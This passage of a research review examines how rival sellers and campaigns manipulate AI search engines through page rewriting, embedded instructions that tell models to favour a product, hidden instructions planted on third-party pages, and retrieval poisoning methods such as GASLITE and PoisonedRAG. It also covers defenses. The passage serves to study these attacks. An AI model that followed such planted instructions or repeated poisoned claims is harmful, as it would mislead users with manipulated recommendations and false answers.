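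Most firms value next month's dollar at nearly a dollar, so they appear patient enough to sustain peace in Hu's model. But the model assumes that each seller learns at the end of each period whether the other attacked. Real sellers see only rankings and citations, which change for many other reasons, and Hu acknowledges that this makes cooperation harder. Patience also doesn't guarantee peace. If each seller expects the other to attack every month, both attacking every month is an equilibrium too, however patient they are.

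Attacks may also be very cheap. Hu compares running costs of about $15 to $450, taken from published experiments, with monthly profits of $1,000 to $100,000. On these figures, c ranges from almost zero to 45% of the market.

### Why limiting attack success can fail

Hu shows that defending against attacks by lowering their success rate, a, can backfire. The immediate gain from an attack is proportional to a, but the damage to the market when both sellers attack is proportional to a², because it happens only if both attacks succeed. Halving a therefore halves the immediate gain but cuts this part of the punishment for attacking to a quarter.

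Suppose δ is 0.6, β is still 0.4, and an attack of strength a costs $10,000 × a², so one that never fails (a = 1) costs $10,000. The table shows how much a seller gains over time by being the first to attack.

| Attack success rate | Gain from breaking the peace |
|---|---|
| 10% | $4,300 |
| 20% | $7,200 |
| 36% | $8,900 |
| 50% | $7,500 |
| 80% | −$4,800 |

If attacks always succeeded 80% of the time, both sellers would hold back, but a defense that cut the rate to 36% would give them a reason to attack. If sellers could instead choose the strength of their attacks, they would already have picked one that succeeds 36% of the time, so lowering the maximum from 80% to 36% would change nothing. Hu calls this a "futile defense region". Limits below 36% reduce the gain from attacking but never remove it, because very weak attacks cost almost nothing.

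A fixed cost solves that last problem. If every attack cost $2,000, regardless of its strength, attacks with a success rate below 11% would become unprofitable. Hu therefore recommends raising the cost of attacks as well as reducing their success.

The backfire effect depends on users leaving when both attacks succeed. If the market kept its full value (β = 1), every cut in the success rate in this example would make attacking less attractive. Hu bases the shrinking market on an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which everyone did worse once everyone attacked. But users may not leave a chatbot over manipulation they can't detect. Hu also suggests that platforms could discourage attacks by letting answers get much worse when both sellers attack, but this would punish users too. Hu's suggestion of demoting the attackers' pages is better because it targets the attackers.

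### Stronger rivals and more of them

Peace lasts only if the seller most tempted to attack holds back. A seller is more tempted when its attacks work more often, cost less, or matter more to it right now. Suppose Alpha's attacks succeed 75% of the time and Beta's 25%, at the original cost of $10,000 each. If both attack every month, Alpha averages $59,000 and Beta $9,000. Alpha's average is more than the $50,000 it gets when neither attacks, so it would attack however patient it was. The stronger side also gained from fighting in the Tullock contest, and in both models an agreement not to seed is least likely when the weaker side most needs one.

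Hu also extends the model to many sellers and concludes that once a substantial number are attacking, cooperation gets easier as more join them, because attackers must share their winnings. However, the formulas for many sellers give attackers more in total than the market contains. When applied to two sellers, they double-count the case where only one attack succeeds, so they disagree with Hu's two-seller formulas.

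The outlook for cooperation is worse when the sellers' shares must add up to the whole market. If attacks cost $1,000 and work half the time, the first of ten cooperating sellers to attack risks a tenth of the market, rather than the half it would risk with two sellers, and could win all of it. The patience threshold rises from 0.74 with two sellers to 0.98 with ten. The other nine would also have to notice the attack, which is harder with more sellers.

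### Competing for citations

Hu's sellers either attack or don't, but most publishers adjust their pages bit by bit. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model this with any number of publishers. Each text is a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings. The chatbot's answer is also a point, an average of the texts it retrieves mixed with what the language model already knows. A publisher's utility is

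u_i = r_i − λ_i × d_i

where r_i is its share of the citations, d_i is how far its text has moved from the original, and λ_i is how much it minds moving. A publisher with 40% of the citations, a d_i of 0.2 and a λ_i of 0.5 has a utility of 0.3. A shop that will write anything to sell a camera has a low λ. A government that wants its own wording about Crimea repeated has a high one.

Publishers take turns making any change that raises their utility. Dekel and colleagues ask whether this process ever stops at a *pure equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which every publisher sticks with one text. Whether it does depends on how the chatbot divides its citations.

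If the platform cites only the text closest to its answer, there may be no pure equilibrium. Dekel and colleagues also show how publishers can keep changing their texts forever. In their example, three texts start at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on a line, and the answer is their average. The first publisher moves to 0.65, halfway between the other two. The answer is now also 0.65, so that publisher gets every citation. The second then moves to 0.675, halfway between its rivals, and takes all the citations. The moves can continue without end, each gaining the mover more than 0.75 in utility, even as the three texts become almost identical. This resembles the all-pay auction, where neither maker could settle on a fixed amount to spend.

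A *softmax* rule is less abrupt. Every text gets some citations, and its share falls smoothly as its distance from the answer grows. Publishers still aren't guaranteed to settle down, because the game is not a *potential game*, in which a single number rises by exactly as much as a publisher's utility whenever that publisher makes a change. That number can't rise forever, so publishers who ignore negligible gains must eventually stop making changes. No such number exists under softmax, and if the rule favors the closest text strongly enough, publishers can again keep changing their texts forever.

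Only one of the rules that Dekel and colleagues examine, a linear one, guarantees that publishers eventually settle on fixed texts. Under this rule, a text's share of the citations falls linearly as its distance from the answer grows relative to the other texts' distances. The guarantee holds only if the answer draws on every publisher's text. That might be true in a small niche, but it isn't true of a chatbot that retrieves a few pages from the whole web. The linear rule also rewards relevance weakly. With five publishers, it can give a perfect page at most 40% of the citations, even if the other four pages are useless.

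Stability was also a poor guide to how well users were served. Dekel and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each set-up with five publishers. When the answers drew on all five texts, the competition always settled under softmax and almost never did under winner-takes-all. Yet winner-takes-all generally gave users more relevant answers and citations, except that its answers were less relevant than those under the other rules when they consisted entirely of publishers' texts, with nothing from the model's own knowledge. Publishers did much worse under winner-takes-all because they kept moving away from what they had wanted to write.

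So constant rewriting by rival publishers doesn't show whether users are gaining or losing. Relevance in this model means only closeness to the question, or to the answer in the case of citations, and a false page about Crimea can be as close as a true one.

Publishers can also leave the platform. Dekel and colleagues mention a 2026 model by Keinan and Ben-Porat in which creators decide whether to share their content with an AI platform. If independent publishers withdraw and influence actors stay, the influence actors' share of the material grows without extra effort on their part, much as state media's share of training data can grow when other sites block crawlers.

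### Penalties and rewards

The platform in these models keeps the same rule throughout, but in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) it responds to what suppliers do. In each round, a supplier looks at the platform's current defense and rewrites its pages to attract more citations. The platform then compares the old and new versions, guesses what the supplier is doing, and updates its defense.

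The platform wants to penalize manipulation without burying good pages. In simplified notation, its best penalty is

penalty = max(0, (B − Kρ)/G)

B is how much manipulated visibility a stronger penalty initially removes, and K is the harm done by burying good pages. G reflects how quickly a stronger penalty stops being worthwhile, and ρ is the correlation between a page's quality and its use of manipulative features. If B is 1 and both K and G are 2, the best penalty is 0.5 when ρ is 0, 0.25 when ρ is 0.25, and zero once ρ reaches 0.5.

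Clear headings, short lists and prominent figures make a page easier to read and also attract citations. If the best pages use these features most, a penalty on them hurts those pages most, so the platform is better off not penalizing them. Publishers may even prefer to manipulate their good pages, which already get more citations and are harder to penalize.

Xu and colleagues simulated five rounds of this game on shopping questions. The supplier used AutoGEO, an automatic rewriting tool, while the platform warned its language model about suspicious patterns. The warnings soon lost most of their effect. By the later rounds, the rewritten pages were worse than the originals, and the answers were worse than they would have been without rewriting. The pages had also accumulated claims that the originals didn't support, such as "over 100 unique dinosaurs" on a page about the video game ARK.

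Penalties alone give a supplier no reason to write anything better, so Xu and colleagues added a reward. The platform gives a rewritten page credit for each fact it makes easier to find, as long as the earlier version supports that fact. A page about earbuds earns credit for bringing forward the eight-hour battery life but not for adding "expert-recommended". The platform subtracts the credit from the page's suspicion score and puts the least suspicious pages first. With this reward, the ARK page ended up with one unsupported claim, compared with four to six under warnings alone.

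Xu and colleagues compare defenses using a Net score, which adds the percentage of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defense removes to the percentage by which their final visibility exceeds the original level. Across three sets of questions and three language models, the reward scored an average of 12.1 points higher than the best of three other defenses, with a lead ranging from 2.2 to 24.1 points.

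The Net score is a strange way to measure protection. On shopping questions with a Gemini model, the published figures imply that rewriting raised the pages' visibility from a baseline of 100 to about 119. The defense then cut it by 14.4%, to about 102, which left it 2.2% above the baseline, for a Net score of 14.4 + 2.2, or 16.6. If the platform had done nothing, visibility would have stayed 19.4% above the baseline, for a Net score of 0 + 19.4, or 19.4. The other defenses scored near zero on these questions largely because rewriting had barely raised visibility before they were applied.

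Ratings of the pages and answers are better evidence, and they show smaller gains. On a scale from 0 to 1, an AI judge rated the factuality of the rewritten shopping pages at 0.82 with the reward and 0.78 with warnings alone. The average rating of the chatbot's answers rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. The reward seems to have improved suppliers' pages somewhat but made little difference to users.

It also checks consistency rather than truth, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They compared each page only with its own earlier version because, when a simulated supplier could create a second page to back up its inventions, many of them went undetected. But a propaganda site could publish a falsehood in the first version of a page and earn credit for making it more prominent in the next. New pages have no earlier version and so earn no credit, which favors established publishers over newcomers.

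Xu and colleagues warn of "citation wars", but in their simulations only one supplier adapts while the competing pages stay the same. If every supplier adapted, each might have to keep adding verifiable facts just to hold its place. That competition would still burden suppliers, but it might leave users better informed than competition through unsupported claims.

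## Experiments with rival sellers optimizing their pages

Contest theory and game models describe how rivals respond, on the assumption that seeding works. Experiments with real language models can measure how much a page gains from rewriting, and how much of that gain remains once rivals rewrite their pages too.

### What one page gains on its own

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named generative engine optimization in *GEO* and ran an early test of it. For each of 1,000 questions, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, and ran the question again. Their main measure of a page's visibility was its share of the words in the answer, with earlier sentences counting for more and the five pages' shares adding up to 100%.

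Unmodified pages averaged a 19.3% share, close to an equal split among five pages. Adding quotations was the most effective of the nine methods, raising the share to 27.2%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, while stuffing the page with keywords, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%. Because the total is fixed, the 7.9 points gained by adding quotations came from the other four pages, which lost about 2 points each.

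That is a relative gain of 41%, but later tests found much smaller gains. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested adding quotations on the same questions with two newer chatbots. The rewritten page's share rose from 20.0% to 22.0% with one chatbot and from 20.2% to 22.6% with the other, relative gains of 10% and 12%. They also used a different model to rewrite the pages, so the newer chatbots may not be the reason the gains were smaller.

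Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, were even more pessimistic. They tested nine rewriting methods on more than 1,900 queries in six domains (retail, video games, books, web questions, news and debates). They measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and domain gave a significant gain. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did, and every method moved retail pages down on average. The best rewrite put a short summary at the top of a retail page and moved it up by an average of 0.36 places. It raised 26% of pages, lowered 13% and left 61% where they were.

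These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because a page can get more words in an answer without the model citing it sooner. A seller that wants its camera listed first should care more about citation order, while a government promoting its own wording should care more about how many of its words appear in the answer.

Position in the model's context mattered far more than any rewrite. When Puerto and colleagues put an unchanged retail page first among the ten that the model read, it moved up by 2.77 places in the answer. Putting it second raised it by 1.78 places, and third by 0.67. First place helped less in other domains, by as little as 0.70 places for news, but it still beat every rewrite. The comparison slightly favors position, because the researchers simply moved the page, and the 2.77 figure doesn't account for the work a seller would have to do to outrank its rivals through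 SEO.

Rewriting can make a page harder to find. Martinez describes a test by Kim and colleagues in which pages first had to be retrieved from a collection of 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body text reduced a page's presence in the top 20 by about 9% and its final citations by 6%. A seller who had tested the rewrite only on pages already in the model's context would have missed this drop.

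### When every page is rewritten

Puerto and colleagues also let up to ten pages adopt the same method at once. In retail and video games, the average gain per adopter fell steadily as more pages adopted it, and approached zero when every page had.

Much of this follows from the arithmetic of ranks. Ten pages fill places one to ten, so their average place is always 5.5. If all ten rewrite, their average gain must be zero, however good the method is. Even a perfect method can only put its *m* adopters in the top *m* places, for an average gain of (10 − *m*)/2. That is 4.5 places for one adopter, 2.5 for five and 0.5 for nine.

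Suppose a weaker method of rewriting moves a page past each unrewritten rival in a net 4% of answers, but gives neither of two rewritten pages an advantage over the other. The only seller to use it, with nine rivals, would gain 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 places, the same as the best retail rewrite.

| Rivals that rewrite | This page does not rewrite | This page rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.36 |
| 4 | −0.16 | +0.20 |
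| 9 | −0.36 | 0 |

The gains in the last column fall to zero even though the method works exactly as well for the tenth adopter as for the first. The decline that Puerto and colleagues measured is therefore no evidence that the model had grown used to the method. (In their product tests the model named only five of the ten products, so real ranks are rougher than this, but it still had a fixed number of places to give out.)

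The incentive to rewrite doesn't fall, because in every row a page does 0.36 places better by rewriting than by holding out, although in the last row rewriting only avoids a loss. If rewriting takes some effort or money, but less than 0.36 places are worth, this is a prisoner's dilemma like the one between Alpha and Beta. Puerto and colleagues averaged only the adopters' gains, so their curve leaves out the holdouts' losses, which would push the remaining pages to adopt.

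Who gets cited can also change a lot even when the average gain is zero. Aggarwal and colleagues ran a second test in which they rewrote all five pages at once. When they added citations to every page, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility, and the page ranked first lost 30.3%. Adding quotations or statistics had similar effects. Each roughly doubled the fifth-ranked page's visibility and reduced the first-ranked page's by more than 20%.

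This suggests that weaker sources can gain even when everyone optimizes, but averaging percentage changes can exaggerate the gains of pages that start with a small share. If a page's share rises from 10% to 20% on one question and falls from 20% to 10% on another, its average change is +25%, even though its average share is the same. The fifth result on Google also may not be from a small publisher, and it already outranks every page outside the top five.

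In a survey, Martinez argues that tests with a single optimizer can't predict an equilibrium, because each page's result depends on what the others do. The survey recommends running tests at several adoption rates and measuring the effect on untreated pages. Martinez is only moderately confident that competition erodes gains, partly because few studies cover the real web. Even the recommended design would not reach an equilibrium, because the experimenter decides which sellers optimize, whereas real sellers would decide for themselves and some would stop when the gain no longer covered the cost.

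### When attacks shrink the total

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) put 50 pages online for fictitious cameras, books and news stories, and asked two live AI search engines, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, for recommendations. The attacking pages carried text telling the model to favour their product. An answer could recommend several products or none, so the results could show every seller losing at once, which shares and ranks can't show because their total never changes.

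In the main experiment, four listings competed and between zero and four of them attacked. A listing did better by attacking, however many others were already doing so. Yet when all four attacked, the engines recommended them less often than when none did. The sellers were therefore worse off even before counting the cost of the attacks, whereas Alpha and Beta lost only what they had spent. The shrinking market in Hu's model is based on this experiment.

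Part of the loss came from models not recommending any product. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models Perplexity offered, often did this when several attacks were present. That is bad for all four sellers, but a user might prefer no recommendation to a manipulated one.

Competition among attackers can also benefit a bystander. Nestaas and colleagues repeated the test with news plugins, which are outside tools that a model can choose to call. Claude 3 Opus normally chose a neutral plugin that collected news from several outlets. A single attacking outlet could get Claude to choose its plugin instead, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or used none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin, so the attackers were chosen less often as their number grew, without the neutral plugin benefiting much.

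A seller can also put the attack text on a page other than its own. Nestaas and colleagues planted instructions on one news page to make Bing cite only a different outlet. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% or more for direct attacks. But in 80% of the successes, the answer never mentioned the page with the instructions. Such hidden attacks would make the retaliation in Hu's model even harder.

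The experiments tested what happens after retrieval. The fictitious pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find them, so most of the questions told the engine to look at the researchers' own website. The systems tested date from 2024. Nestaas and colleagues reported the attacks to the companies in March of that year, and Microsoft has since changed Bing to resist them. The success rates therefore describe past systems, though the incentive to attack could return with any method that platforms fail to block.

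Ordinary marketing claims are harder to block than hidden instructions. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested one kind, claims of clinical evidence, on GPT-4o-mini and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. An unknown brand again gained a great deal when it alone made such claims, but very little when all its unknown rivals made them too. The models had to pick one product each time, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would otherwise have refused to choose. It therefore tested the incentives again, but not whether the total shrinks.

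### Rivals that adapt

In the experiments described so far, every adopter uses the same kind of rewrite, whatever the competing pages look like. Sourirajan and colleagues built a rewriter that takes those pages into account. A small language model, the selector, reads the question and all five pages, then picks a combination from 15 rewriting strategies, such as adding statistics or cutting length. A larger model then rewrites the page. The researchers tried up to 50 combinations on each training example and trained the selector to prefer those that had won the largest share of the answer.

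They tested it with zero to four of the four competing pages already rewritten (adoption rates of 0% to 80%). The simulated rivals used a random mix of strategies, added quotations, or applied AutoGEO, the rewriting tool from Xu and colleagues' simulation. The table shows the target page's average share of the answer.

| Method used by the target page | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: no rivals rewrite | gpt-oss-120b: average of all five rates | Meta's Llama 3.3: no rivals rewrite | Llama 3.3: average of all five rates |
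|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 20.0 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| AutoGEO | 27.2 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| AgenticGEO, another automatic rewriter | 28.0 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 23.6 |
| The selector | 32.6 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 25.9 |

The selector won the largest share in every column. With gpt-oss-120b, its share fell by only 11.4% as adoption rose from 0% to 80%. Sourirajan and colleagues take this as evidence that awareness of competitors becomes more valuable as competition grows, but the table gives only weak support. With gpt-oss-120b, the selector's lead over AgenticGEO was 4.7 points both at 0% adoption and on average across the five adoption rates. With Llama 3.3, its lead shrank from 2.8 points to 2.3. The selector seems to rewrite pages better at every level of competition, without its advantage growing as more rivals optimize.

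The selector's advantage would probably disappear if the rivals used one too. None of the simulated rivals had a selector, and none could respond to the target page's changes, which always came last. If all five publishers used selectors, their shares would still add up to 100, so the average would return to about 20. Some pages might keep an advantage because they had better material. The publishers might also keep revising their pages indefinitely, as in some versions of Dekel and colleagues' model. But each would still have a reason to keep its selector, because a publisher that stopped rewriting its page would fall behind.

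Such a race might harm users. An AI judge's score for faithfulness to the original pages fell from 8.29 without rewriting to 4.90 with the selector's rewrites. The judge checked only for differences from the original, so it penalized adding a true statistic as much as adding an invented one. The rewrites did cover more of the key points, scoring 7.48 instead of 6.60. If everyone used the selector, users might therefore get fuller answers from less reliable pages, while no publisher gained on average.

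*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) followed a population of pages through 20 rounds of rewriting. It used 20 queries from each of C-SEO Bench's six domains, with five to ten pages per query. In each round, one model ranked the pages, and a program identified the features, such as length or the number of statistics, that distinguished the top 10%. A second model then rewrote about 29% of the other pages to resemble those top pages, under instructions not to invent facts. A third model judged the quality of the pages.

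A page's resemblance to the winners became a weaker sign of its quality in all six domains. For web questions, the correlation between the two fell from 0.20 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 would mean that the pages most like the winners were always the best. In retail it fell from 0.11 to 0.06. When pages in three of the domains were instead rewritten to copy randomly chosen features, the correlation fell much less or not at all, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the decline.

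The damage was limited, however. Quality stayed about the same in several domains and rose in retail, and the pages hardly became more alike. The correlations were also weak from the start, so copying the winners was never a good way to improve a page. Because the ranking model didn't change during the 20 rounds, the experiment can't show whether a platform that updated its ranking would have stopped the decline.

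### Famous brands and newcomers

A newcomer can overtake a famous brand when it is the only seller optimizing its page. In one of Nestaas and colleagues' tests, Bing recommended a fictitious camera 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one. Real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm had a rate of 57.9%.

Chu and Hou tested what happens when more newcomers try the same thing. They gave each model ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and ingredients, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When all the descriptions were neutral, the models chose the real brand every time. The researchers then added claims of clinical evidence, some fabricated, to the descriptions of one or more invented brands and kept the real brand's description neutral. The last column below divides the remaining recommendations equally among the brands with such claims.

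| Invented brands making claims | Real brand recommended | Average for each brand making claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

One newcomer alone won 80.2% of recommendations, but nine newcomers won only 6.2% between them. Chu and Hou explain that when every newcomer makes the same claim, it no longer sets any of them apart, so the model defaults to the familiar name. In the Tullock contest, by contrast, extra challengers with the same stakes would have taken a larger combined share from the incumbent.

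How quickly the famous brand recovered depended on the model. When three newcomers made claims, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each chose the famous brand 72% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini chose it only 22% of the time. When nine newcomers made claims, GPT-4o-mini was back to choosing the famous brand 96% of the time, while Gemini still chose a newcomer 15% of the time.

In Chu and Hou's experiment, the invented brands were invisible from the start. Those that made no claims got nothing whether or not others did, and when all nine made claims, each got slightly more than nothing. Chu and Hou call this competition a prisoner's dilemma and warn that brands which don't optimize become invisible, but the brands they tested would end up worse off than they started only if making claims had some downside.

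If making claims had a cost, some newcomers would stay out. At a cost equal to the value of 5% of the recommendations, each newcomer would profit if three entered but lose money if six did. Entry would therefore stop somewhere between three and six, leaving the famous brand with roughly 55% to 75% of recommendations. The brand would permanently lose a good part of its market, even though its dominance returns in the last row of the table.

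The famous brand could also respond, but neither experiment allowed this. If it matched a lone challenger's claims, the two descriptions would be equivalent again, and the model would presumably return to the familiar name. This would favour incumbents even if claims cost every seller the same. None of these experiments gave one seller a bigger budget or more pages than another, so they provide little evidence about resource advantages other than being well known.

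Brand fame mattered much less when the products differed. In Chu and Hou's head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand rated 0.1 stars higher than the real one won 64% of the time, compared with 6% when the two were identical. Claude switched to the invented brand in only 22% of cases, less often than the other two models. A newcomer with a better product may therefore only need to make sure that the model sees the evidence, but a newcomer that invents evidence could benefit in the same way.

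A seller's page can influence the model's answer only if it reaches the model. Chu and Hou tested a simple retrieval step that compared ten product descriptions with the question and passed on the five closest matches. The famous brand's description ranked too low to reach the model, and its recommendation rate fell to zero. When all ten descriptions got through, the earlier results returned. Commercial search engines usually favor established brands instead. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that these engines reward links from other sites and an established presence, which small publishers struggle to obtain. An incumbent whose page already comes first in the context has an advantage that no rewrite in C-SEO Bench came close to matching.

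## Experiments with contradictory planted answers

Rival sellers can appear in the same list of recommendations, but a model usually gives only one answer to a factual question. If one campaign plants pages claiming that a candidate won a debate and another plants pages claiming that she lost it, normally only one can succeed. In *PoisonArena*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven published methods of *data poisoning* against each other in such contests. Data poisoning means planting material in a training set or document collection to change a model's behavior. Here the attackers planted pages in a collection that the model searched before answering.

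### Seven attackers, one question

Chen and colleagues drew 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a public set of Google queries, excluding those with few plausible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. They generated several wrong answers to each question, checked that these were about equally easy to promote, and rotated them among the attackers so that no attack method always had an easier answer. Each attacker planted five pages supporting its answer. A retriever then picked the five pages that best matched the question and passed them to Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

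Each attack method first ran alone. Random groups of two or more attackers then targeted the same question in a simulation of many rounds. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. The retrieval columns show how many of the five retrieval places an attacker's pages took.

| Method | Success alone | Success in competition | Places alone | Places in competition | Score (θ) |
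|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 100% | 99.6% | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 12% | 98% | 18% | 0.11 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 8% | 97% | 10% | −0.23 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 99% | 16% | −0.14 |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% | 85% | 28% | −0.35 |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 0.8% | 45% | 0.8% | −0.53 |
| GARAG | 7% | 0.6% | 63% | 1.5% | −0.56 |

(The white-box version of PoisonedRAG uses the retriever's internal workings, and the black-box version does not. ContentPoison needs so much computing time that Chen and colleagues tested it on only 20 questions.)

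Competition cut the success rate of every method except GASLITE by more than three-quarters. The pattern was similar when Chen and colleagues gave the planted pages to five stronger models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. GASLITE's success rate in competition ranged from 46% to 56%, and no other method got above 17%.

### Why a weaker attack can beat a stronger one

AdvDecoding succeeded much less often than black-box PoisonedRAG when each attacked alone, but when the two competed, the model gave AdvDecoding's answer 39% of the time and PoisonedRAG's 34%. Alone, each method had filled nearly all five retrieval places because ordinary pages rarely outranked its own, so those tests couldn't show which method's pages ranked higher. When they competed, AdvDecoding took 66% of the places. By guaranteeing every method one page in front of the model, Chen and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG's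 text was more persuasive, but much of that text never reached the model when the two methods competed.

After an attack gets its pages retrieved, those pages must still persuade the model. CorpusPoison took between 64% and 73% of the retrieved places against AdvDecoding and the two versions of PoisonedRAG, but lost to all three on the model's answer. CorpusPoison's designers built it only to get pages retrieved, so Chen and colleagues had to add the false claims themselves. The outcome also depends on the model. With Vicuna 7B, an older model, black-box PoisonedRAG beat AdvDecoding by 59% to 24%, although AdvDecoding's pages again held two-thirds of the places.

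GASLITE was strong at both steps. It took more than 99% of the places from each rival, so the cutoff worked much like an all-pay auction. Its rivals had more room when the model read ten pages instead of five. On average, about 3.75 of GASLITE's five pages were among those ten during competition, and both versions of PoisonedRAG succeeded more often than they had with five.

### Did competition hurt the strongest attacker?

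GASLITE's drop in success from 87% to 58% is hard to reconcile with the other results. Its pages filled almost every place in the rounds it entered, so the model read nearly the same text as when GASLITE attacked alone. Its success stayed above 80% in the separate tests with two to four attackers and was at least 87% in every head-to-head contest.

Chen and colleagues define a method's success rate in competition as the rounds it won divided by the rounds it took part in. They don't explain the gap between GASLITE's 87% and 56%, but dividing by all the rounds, including those GASLITE sat out, would account for it. If groups of two to seven attackers are equally common, the average group includes 4.5 of the seven methods, so each method takes part in 64% of the rounds, and 64% of 87% is 56%. In that case, competition barely affected GASLITE, and the table also understates the other methods'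 rates. White-box PoisonedRAG would have succeeded about 19% of the time rather than 12%, still a steep fall from 84%.

The published retrieval figures are also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues write on their project page that GASLITE's retrieval score drops to 0.2 as the number of attackers increases, but the leaderboard on the same page lists 0.9955. The head-to-head results support the higher figure. The 0.2 may belong to white-box PoisonedRAG, which scored 0.18 in the simulation.

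### The Bradley–Terry score

The last column of the table comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way to turn the results of many contests into one strength score, θ, for each player. The chance that attacker i beats attacker j is

P(i beats j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j)

GASLITE has a score of 1.69 and white-box PoisonedRAG has 0.11. Since e^1.69 is about 5.42 and e^0.11 is about 1.12, GASLITE should win 5.42/(5.42 + 1.12), or 83%, of the rounds that either method wins. This is the Tullock formula for two rivals with r = 1, except that e^θ, where θ is a method's score, replaces spending.

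GASLITE did far better than that in direct competition with PoisonedRAG: the model gave GASLITE's answer 87% of the time and PoisonedRAG's 0.05% of the time. The simulation stopped once the ranking of the attackers had been stable for a set number of rounds. The gaps between their scores may still have been growing, so the scores are safer to read as a ranking than as odds.

The score also leaves out any round that nobody wins, because it is calculated only from rounds in which one campaign beats another. If two campaigns canceled each other out on half of all questions, their scores would look the same as if one or the other had won every time.

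### Effort and budgets

Every attacker in PoisonArena planted the same number of pages, so the experiments don't test whether the side with more money wins. Chen and colleagues did vary that number for all attackers together, from one page to five. Only GASLITE benefited from planting more pages, while the other methods did worse because their pages ranked too low to reach the model. Extra pages seem to help little when an actor's pages rank that low, although a rich actor could also pay for a better method.

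In another test, one attacker could see what its rival had already planted. Against CorpusPoison, ContentPoison succeeded 10% of the time when both attacked at once, 0% when it went first, and 40% when it went second. The test used 20 questions, so these figures are rough.

Responding to a strong rival could take much more computing time. White-box PoisonedRAG normally needed 265 seconds on one graphics chip to prepare its attack on a question. When GASLITE had already planted its pages, PoisonedRAG needed 4,155 seconds, almost 16 times as long, and GASLITE still remained dominant. Against any other rival, PoisonedRAG needed at most 540 seconds. This is a small piece of evidence for escalation, but each attacker moved only once. In a real race, GASLITE's user could respond in turn, or the loser could give up.

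### What happens to the correct answer

An attack can fail because the model gave a rival's false answer or because it answered correctly. The attacks cancel out in a way that helps users only if the model answers correctly. Chen and colleagues don't report how often it did, but their head-to-head results put some limits on that rate.

When the two versions of PoisonedRAG competed, the white-box falsehood appeared in 62% of answers and the black-box falsehood in 30%. The share of answers containing neither was therefore between 8%, if no answer contained both, and 38%, if the black-box falsehood appeared only alongside the white-box one. When the white-box version attacked alone, 16% of answers were free of its falsehood, so adding a rival may have halved the share of answers without a planted falsehood or more than doubled it. Answers without a planted falsehood could still be wrong in other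 ways.

Contradictory falsehoods don't always displace each other. When AdvDecoding competed with white-box PoisonedRAG on a smaller Llama model, AdvDecoding succeeded 52% of the time and PoisonedRAG 70%. Those rates add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the answers must have contained both falsehoods.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, counted correct answers but used only one attacker. In their strictest test, the model read ten passages. Six supported a planted falsehood, two supported the correct answer and two were filler. The table compares this test with normal retrieval for two open models.

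| | Correct | Planted answer | No answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-72B**, no attack | 47% | 1% | 20% | 32% |
| **Qwen2.5-72B**, six planted passages | 19% | 21% | 36% | 24% |
| **gpt-oss-120b**, no attack | 45% | 1% | 27% | 28% |
| **gpt-oss-120b**, six planted passages | 18% | 21% | 20% | 41% |

The attack failed 79% of the time by the usual measure, but correct answers still fell by more than half. The scoring was strict about wording, and some of gpt-oss-120b's wrong answers came from output that was cut short. When the six planted passages were almost identical, Qwen gave the planted answer 4% of the time, compared with 23% when their wording varied. It answered correctly 16% of the time with the near-identical passages and 19% with the varied ones, so the near-identical passages reduced accuracy slightly more, even though they produced the planted answer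 less often.

Two campaigns could therefore both fail and still leave users without the right answer. That outcome would hurt a camera maker, but it may suit a government that only wants to create doubt. PoisonArena also has no attacker that promotes the truth. In many real disputes one side is right, and the pages it plants would add to the correct ones rather than replace them.

Defenses reduced the attackers' success without changing which method was strongest. Of the three defenses that Chen and colleagues tried, TrustRAG did best overall. When each attacker acted alone, TrustRAG cut black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 74% to 5%, but GASLITE's only from 87% to 80%. InstructRAG raised black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 74% to 87% when that attacker acted alone, but lowered it from 8% to 5% in competition. Testing a defense against a single attacker can therefore make it look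 worse than it would when attackers compete. These figures don't show whether the model gave correct answers when a defense stopped the false ones.

### How models choose between conflicting documents

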